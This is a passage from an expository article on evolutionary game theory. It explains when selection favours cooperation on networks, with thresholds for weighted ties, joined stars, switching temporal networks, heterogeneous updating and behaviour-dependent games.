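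More rounds would probably not have restored cooperation in the unsuccessful experiments. In Madrid it had settled at a low level well before the end, and in Aragón it was still falling slowly after 50 rounds. When Grujić, Röhl and colleagues simulated the update rules they had fitted to the German data, a fixed grid gave no advantage even in much larger populations. Short games are more of a problem for the successful online experiment, because its evidence of stability comes from seven rounds and cooperation in Madrid took about 25 to settle. The first experiment by Rand and colleagues is stronger evidence of stability because it lasted 50 rounds, but it tested only one benefit-to-cost ratio, with two neighbours per player.

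### How many neighbours experiments have covered

People in these experiments had between two and ten neighbours, except for a few pupils in Aragón who had up to 16. The mean in the French high school's friendship network, 6, is within this range. The means were much higher in the school's contact network (36) and the college Facebook networks (39 to 83).

The range is even narrower for combinations in which b/c exceeded the threshold. Rand and colleagues tested these only with two and four neighbours. Their sessions with six neighbours had ratios of at most 6, so they show that cooperation declines below the threshold but do not test whether it holds above it. Players in the Aragón grid had four neighbours.

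Testing whether cooperation spreads with 36 neighbours would require extreme payoffs. In a regular network of 1,000 people, b/c would have to exceed 38.7. If helping cost 10 points per neighbour, as in the online experiment, a cooperator would pay 360 points per round and each neighbour would have to gain more than 387. One cooperating neighbour would cover a player's whole cost, and if everyone cooperated, each player would earn over 13,500 points per round. People might cooperate at such payoffs without copying anyone, so their cooperation would be weak evidence for the mechanism. Keeping b/c at 6 and raising the number of neighbours from 4 to 36 would be more informative. If the rule applies to people, the stable cooperation seen with four neighbours should disappear.

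## What to change when the threshold is out of reach

Few acts of help are worth 36 times what they cost, so a population as well connected as the French school will usually fall short of the threshold. One can then change either the network, including how people learn from their neighbours on it, or the assumption that payoffs stay the same whatever people do.

### One strong tie each

In a large population with death-birth updating, the threshold is roughly 1 divided by the chance that a two-step random walk returns to its start. Allen and colleagues interpret this chance as the probability that a neighbour you choose will choose you back. With 36 equal ties, the chance is 1 in 36. The chance is higher when ties differ in strength, because two people who favour each other often choose each other.

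Suppose everyone has one tie of weight w and k ties of weight 1. The weight determines both how often two people interact and how often one copies the other. You choose your strong partner with probability w/(w + k), and your partner chooses you back with the same probability. You choose one of your other neighbours with probability k/(w + k), and that neighbour chooses you back with probability 1/(w + k). The total chance of a returned choice is (w² + k)/(w + k)², so

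(b/c)* = (w + k)²/(w² + k).

The table shows the result for people with one strong tie and 36 weak ones.

| Weight of the strong tie, w | Share of interactions with the strong partner | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 |
| 10 | 22% | 15.6 |
| 36 | 50% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 74% | 1.8 |

People can keep all their neighbours but interact more with some than with others. Someone with 37 neighbours who spends half their interactions with one of them has an "effective degree" of only about four, in the terminology of *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*.

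As with friends and contacts at the school, this works only if people both help and copy their strong partner more. If they do only one of these, the threshold stays at 37. Pairing colleagues for work would achieve little if they kept picking up habits from the whole office.

In a small group where everybody has ties to everybody else, the strong tie must be even stronger. Allen and colleagues show that in a group of N, its weight w must exceed √N + 2, or no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread. In a group of 100, w must therefore exceed 12. The benefit-to-cost threshold for that group is about 62 at w = 20 and about 10 at w = 50.

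### Unequal weights under birth-death updating

Giving each member one strong tie does not help under birth-death updating, where cooperation fails on every network whose members all have the same total tie weight. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that unequal totals can remove this obstacle. If a network has at least six members and a path that visits each of them once, its tie weights can be chosen to bring the threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

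The method relies on members whom others rarely replace. Suppose A has a tie of weight 1 to such a protected member and a tie of weight 100 to B. The protected member sends all its offspring to A, while A sends only one in 101 back and the rest to B. Over time, A and B adopt the protected member's strategy. Two such trios then compete as units. Nearly all interactions are within a trio, so members of a cooperating trio earn about b − c and members of a defecting trio earn about 0.

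The weights have to differ enormously for the threshold to approach 1. Nearly all offspring then replace a member with the same strategy, so a takeover can take a very long time. The threshold also depends on where new cooperators appear. If they appear in random places, a path of five members can have a threshold just above 7. But if they arise as mutant offspring, no weights on that path can make selection favour cooperation, because a protected place rarely receives any offspring. *The resource cost of cooperative invasion* (2026) describes the same conflict, where protecting a lineage makes its founding place harder for a new mutant to reach. Chowdhury's result shows that cooperation is possible on some networks under birth-death updating, but it is far from a practical recommendation.

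### Joining groups at their hubs

Rearranging ties can help even if they all have the same strength. In a star, one hub has ties to many leaves, and the leaves have no other ties. A star has no finite threshold, for the same reason as the two teams whose members have ties only to the other team. Adding one tie between the hubs of two equal stars lowers the threshold to 5/2 if payoffs are averages and the stars have many leaves.

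With m stars and ties between all their hubs, Allen and colleagues find a threshold of (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). We can derive this by following cooperation from star to star under weak selection:

1. The first cooperator has to take over its own star, where cooperators are at a disadvantage. The cost of helping lowers its chance of doing so by a fraction δc.
2. When the hub of a defecting star dies, a cooperating hub can compete for its place. The cooperating hub earns about b − c, and its rivals, the defecting leaves, earn nothing. This raises the cooperator's chance by a fraction δ(b − c).
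3. The new hub's strategy must then spread to the leaves and survive there. Cooperating leaves trail defecting leaves by c, which lowers the chance of success by a fraction δc/2.

Steps 2 and 3 occur m − 1 times, so cooperation has the advantage when

(m − 1)(b − c − c/2) > c,

which rearranges to the formula. The threshold is 2 for three stars and 1.6 for ten. With many stars it approaches 3/2, the exceptional case of a threshold below the mean degree.

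In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018), Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues calculated thresholds for many other ways of joining groups. The table combines some of their results with those of Allen and colleagues. All these results are for large groups, death-birth updating and averaged payoffs.

| Arrangement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One star | none |
| One star whose leaves also have ties in pairs | 8 |
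| Two equal stars, joined at the hubs | 2.5 |
| Two equal stars, joined by a leaf of each | 3 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs, one with ten times as many leaves | 4.5 |
| Two complete groups of n, joined by one tie | about n² |
| Two complete groups of n, joined through a chain of two intermediaries | about 4n |
| Ten complete groups of n, all joined through one intermediary | about 1.25n |

Joining works much less well for complete groups, where everyone is tied to everyone else. In groups of 37, each person has 36 neighbours, as in the school. Joining two such groups by one tie gives a threshold of around 1,400, and joining ten through one intermediary gives about 46. Selection can then favour cooperation in principle, but both thresholds are still higher than in a large regular network where each person has 36 neighbours.

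The very low thresholds therefore require most people to have only one neighbour. Reorganising a school into stars would make cooperation easier mainly by removing nearly all the relationships in which students could help each other.

*Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games* (Svoboda and Chatterjee, 2025) goes beyond weak selection. By Chowdhury's summary, for any b/c above 1 and any fixed strength of selection, one can construct large enough networks that favour cooperation under death-birth updating with summed payoffs. A designer with complete control over the ties could build such a network, but real social networks need not resemble one.

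### Ties that change over time

The French students' 36 contacts accumulated over a week, so each student had far fewer at any one moment. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, worked out when selection favours cooperation on networks whose structure switches at random times that don't depend on anyone's behaviour. In their main example, half the population forms a star and the other half a complete group, with a single tie between them. At each switch, the two halves swap structures.

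If this network never switches and has 17 or more members, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread. If each member updates once, on average, between switches, the threshold in a large population is about 7. In a larger example with four stars, four complete groups and 1,200 members, switching lowers the threshold from 188 to 3.5.

Switching helps because cooperators spread through a star faster than they disappear from a complete group. On the fixed network, cooperators take over the star but do not spread in the complete group, where many defectors exploit any cooperator who gets in. Eventually a defector reaches the star's hub and cooperation there collapses. If the two halves swap structures before then, the defectors' half becomes a star in which cooperators can spread, while the cooperators' half becomes a complete group in which they decline slowly.

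The advantage disappears if switches are too rare. In the two-community example, cooperation is again impossible if each member updates more than about 2.4N times between switches. The network also needs distinct communities that swap densities, so that the dense one becomes sparse and the sparse one dense. Switching between two random networks without communities breaks up clusters of cooperators and makes cooperation harder. So does alternating between periods when everyone has few ties and periods when everyone has many. In networks of 100 members, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin found that very uneven densities roughly doubled the threshold compared with equal ones. Irregular timing typically lowered the threshold by about 20 per cent, because long quiet periods let clusters form.

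Changing ties can also reverse the usual disadvantage of uneven networks. Li, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, simulated imitation updating on networks of 200 members with an average of six neighbours each. Scale-free networks had a higher threshold than regular ones when all ties were permanently active. They had the lower threshold when a random 30 per cent of ties were active at a time, but at 70 per cent regular networks did again.

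Li, Meng and colleagues explain this by speed. A cooperator on a scale-free network is less likely to take over, but when it does, it does so faster, which matters if the ties soon change. They found the same pattern in contact data from 113 people at a conference. Compared with regular networks with as many ties, the real contacts favoured cooperation when divided into half-hour periods and hindered it when divided into six-hour periods. A threshold for a real population can therefore depend on the period over which one adds up contacts.

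Other studies confirm that changing ties does not guarantee more cooperation. The simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks* (2016) generally produced more cooperation when ties changed, except when ties changed about as fast as strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks* (2021) found that selection favoured cooperation on one sequence of real contacts but spite on another.

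Varying whom people learn from is sometimes enough. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) keeps the network for helping fixed and makes only some of its ties available for learning at any time. On a regular network of 50 members with eight neighbours each, this lowered the threshold, more so when fewer ties were available. A permanent restriction would not do the same in a large population. If everyone helps eight people and always copies the same two of them, the earlier formula gh/l still gives a threshold of 8. So the benefit seems to come from changing the sources of information, not just from having fewer of them.

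### Hubs that learn differently

People can also differ in how they update (dynamical heterogeneity). In the model in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026), the number of neighbours a person consults, s, and the weight they give their own payoff, θ, vary from person to person. On scale-free networks, the threshold falls if hubs both consult more neighbours and give more weight to their own payoffs. On regular networks, it makes little difference who has the high values of s and θ.

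Cooperation becomes harder when everyone gives more weight to their own payoff, but surprisingly, it can become easier when only hubs do so and their weight is high. As the hubs' weight rises, the threshold first rises and then falls, in some cases below its level when hubs ignore their own payoffs. A likely reason is that a hub that gives its own payoff a very high weight seldom changes strategy, so its neighbours have time to copy it. A cooperating hub then benefits from its new cooperating neighbours, while a defecting hub loses the people it exploits. *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023) had already shown that scale-free networks can favour cooperation if people update at different rates.

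Wang looked for this pattern among 464,853 software developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. The hubs were the 5 per cent with the most collaborators, and cooperation meant working on other people's projects. A hub's collaborators had an average cooperation score of 0.33 when the hub had a low θ and had not looked at any collaborator's work that day, and 0.54 when the hub had a high θ and had looked at some. As in the model, cooperation fell and then rose as the hub's θ increased.

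These data support the model only weakly, because they are correlational and measure behaviour on a single day. Wang estimated θ from how consistently developers behaved and how often they rejected outsiders' contributions, which is not the same as measuring the weight they gave to their own payoffs. θ still predicted cooperation in comparisons that controlled for project owner, number of collaborators and recent activity, but looking at collaborators' work did not reliably predict it.

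It also matters whether cooperators and defectors are equally reluctant to change strategy. Wang shows that when payoffs have only a small effect, selection favours cooperators regardless of b/c if they give more weight to their own payoffs than defectors do. Cooperators succeed because they are slower to switch, so defectors would have the same advantage if they were slower instead.

### Games that respond to behaviour

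All these changes leave the benefit and cost fixed. In 2019 Su and colleagues instead let each tie switch between two donation games. Helping costs c in both, but the benefit is b1 in the better game and b2 in the worse one. If both neighbours cooperate, they play the better game next. After any other outcome, they play the worse one. In a large regular population with death-birth updating, a lone cooperator is then more likely to take over than a lone defector when

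b1/c > k − (k − 1)(b1 − b2)/(2c).

With 100 neighbours and b1 − b2 = c, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. Benefits of b1 = 51c and b2 = 50c would therefore be enough, although each is only about half of what a fixed game requires. With 36 neighbours, the threshold falls from 36 to 18.5. If b1 − b2 = 2c, the threshold falls to 1 for any number of neighbours.

A small difference has such a large effect because it lowers a defector's payoff from every cooperating neighbour. Under weak selection, strategies change slowly compared with the games, so two cooperators nearly always play the better game and a mixed pair the worse one. The cooperator in a mixed pair loses nothing by playing the worse game, since a defector gives no help in either game, but the defector receives b2 instead of b1.

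This changes the competition for a vacant place. With a fixed game, a cooperator leads a competing defector by b − ck. Now it leads by b1 − ck, plus b1 − b2 for each of the defector's cooperating neighbours. The defector has almost no such neighbours when cooperators are rare and nearly k − 1 when they are common. The average number over all frequencies of cooperators is (k − 1)/2, which gives the formula.

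The changing game therefore does little for cooperators while they are rare. Su and colleagues test only whether ρC exceeds ρD. Meeting the other thresholds for regular networks also guarantees that a lone cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N, which depends more on the early stages. For that requirement, the same calculation replaces (k − 1)/2 with (k² − k + 1)/(3k). The threshold is then about 67 instead of 50.5 for 100 neighbours, and about 24 instead of 18.5 for 36. These are still large reductions, but the figure of 50.5 is not quite comparable with a fixed game's threshold.

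### Transitions that raise the threshold

The effect depends on which behaviour leads to which game. The table gives the thresholds that Su and colleagues found for 100 neighbours and b1 − b2 = c.

| After both cooperate | After only one cooperates | Threshold for b1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Better game | Worse game | 50.5 |
| Better game | Better game | 100 |
| Worse game | Worse game | 101 |
| Worse game | Better game | 150.5 |

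The game that follows mutual defection doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody helps and the size of the benefit is irrelevant. The threshold is 101 when every cooperator plays the worse game, because that game's benefit, b2, must exceed 100c, so b1 must exceed 101c. In the last case, a defector gets more from a cooperator than another cooperator does, which makes exploitation more rewarding and raises the threshold to 150.5.

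If the game changes for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as the seasons, cooperators and defectors experience the same mix of games. So only the average benefit matters, and it still has to exceed kc.

The games must also change separately on each tie. Su and colleagues note that if everyone shares one environment and defection is the better choice in each of its states, defection remains the better choice as the environment changes. A common pasture is therefore a poor example of their mechanism, because overgrazing harms careful and careless herders alike. A better example is a grass and the fungus living inside it. The fungus makes compounds that protect the grass, and a healthier grass supplies the fungus with more nutrients. This resembles reciprocity, but neither partner needs to recognise or punish a cheat.

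Su and colleagues also considered limiting the transitions to the games of members competing for a vacant place, instead of updating every game at once. With b1 − b2 = c, this raises the threshold from 2.5 to about 2.7 for four neighbours, and from 50.5 to 50.8 for 100.

Changing games can even help under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, where no fixed benefit is large enough. In a large regular population, the condition for ρC to exceed ρD is

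b1 − b2 > 2c,

regardless of the number of neighbours. Under these rules, the network gives cooperators no advantage, so their lead per interaction is the same as in a fully mixed population. If a share p of the population cooperates, a defector loses p(b1 − b2) to the worse game and a cooperator pays c. Since p averages one half over the whole range, the loss outweighs the cost when b1 − b2 exceeds 2c.

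### Uneven networks, small populations and other games

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, extended this approach to uneven and finite networks. A defector's benefit from a cooperator now differs from what another cooperator would receive, so a payoff depends on the combination of two strategies. The coalescence method must therefore trace three random walks back to a common ancestor instead of two. Their test is whether ρC exceeds 1/N under death-birth updating. With b1 − b2 = c, the thresholds are:

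| Network | Fixed game | Changing game |
|---|---|---|
| A scale-free network | 9.92 | 6.84 |
| Two large stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| A large star whose leaves also have ties in pairs | 8 | 5.6 |

Simulations of the scale-free network closely matched the calculation. The changing game also lowered the threshold on small real networks, including those of a karate club and a group of macaques. But Zhang and colleagues assume the game on each tie has already adjusted to the two players' strategies, which they describe as an approximation. They also found that the changing game barely affected how long cooperation took to spread.

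In a fully mixed population, the difference between the two games' benefits, b1 − b2, has to exceed 3c, compared with 2c under the weaker test of whether ρC exceeds ρD. Zhang and colleagues say that exceeding 3c turns a negative threshold into a positive one, but their formula then gives an upper limit on the benefit instead of a lower one. With N = 100 and b1 − b2 = 4c, selection favours cooperation only if b1/c is below about 36. Larger benefits help defectors slightly more, because a cooperator never receives its own help. If b1 − b2 stays fixed as the benefits grow, this disadvantage eventually outweighs the gain from the changing game.

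The same effect limits the rule b1 − b2 > 2c. Under pairwise comparison in a population of 100, Zhang and colleagues found that the rule works well when b2 is 2 or 3 times the cost. When b2 is 100 times the cost, b1 − b2 has to be about 4c. The rule therefore needs a population much larger than both b2/c and the number of neighbours.

Rewarding mutual cooperation with a better game can also backfire if the game is not a donation game. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator receives the benefit it produces, as when one of two drivers clears the road for both. If the benefit shrinks after one player defects, the lone cooperator loses too. For two large stars joined at their hubs, this transition raises the snowdrift threshold from 0.89 to 1.07. Zhang and colleagues found that it also hinders cooperation in a two-player public goods game, where contributors get back half of what they produce.

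Whether the transition changes the benefit or the cost matters for the same reason. If cooperators incur a low cost when they meet each other and a higher one when they meet a defector, the exploited cooperator bears the extra cost. This makes cooperation harder than it would be if the cost were always low.

Finally, cooperation may improve conditions and so make defection more tempting. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, studied ties that tend to become richer when people cooperate and poorer when they defect. Each player does better by cooperating on a poor tie and by defecting on a rich one. With strong selection, a fully mixed population could end up with only cooperators or only defectors, depending on where it started, or cycle endlessly. On sparse networks, the share of cooperators could instead settle at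 a stable intermediate level. In such a population, there may be no benefit-to-cost threshold above which cooperation takes over, because the spread of cooperation makes defection worthwhile again.
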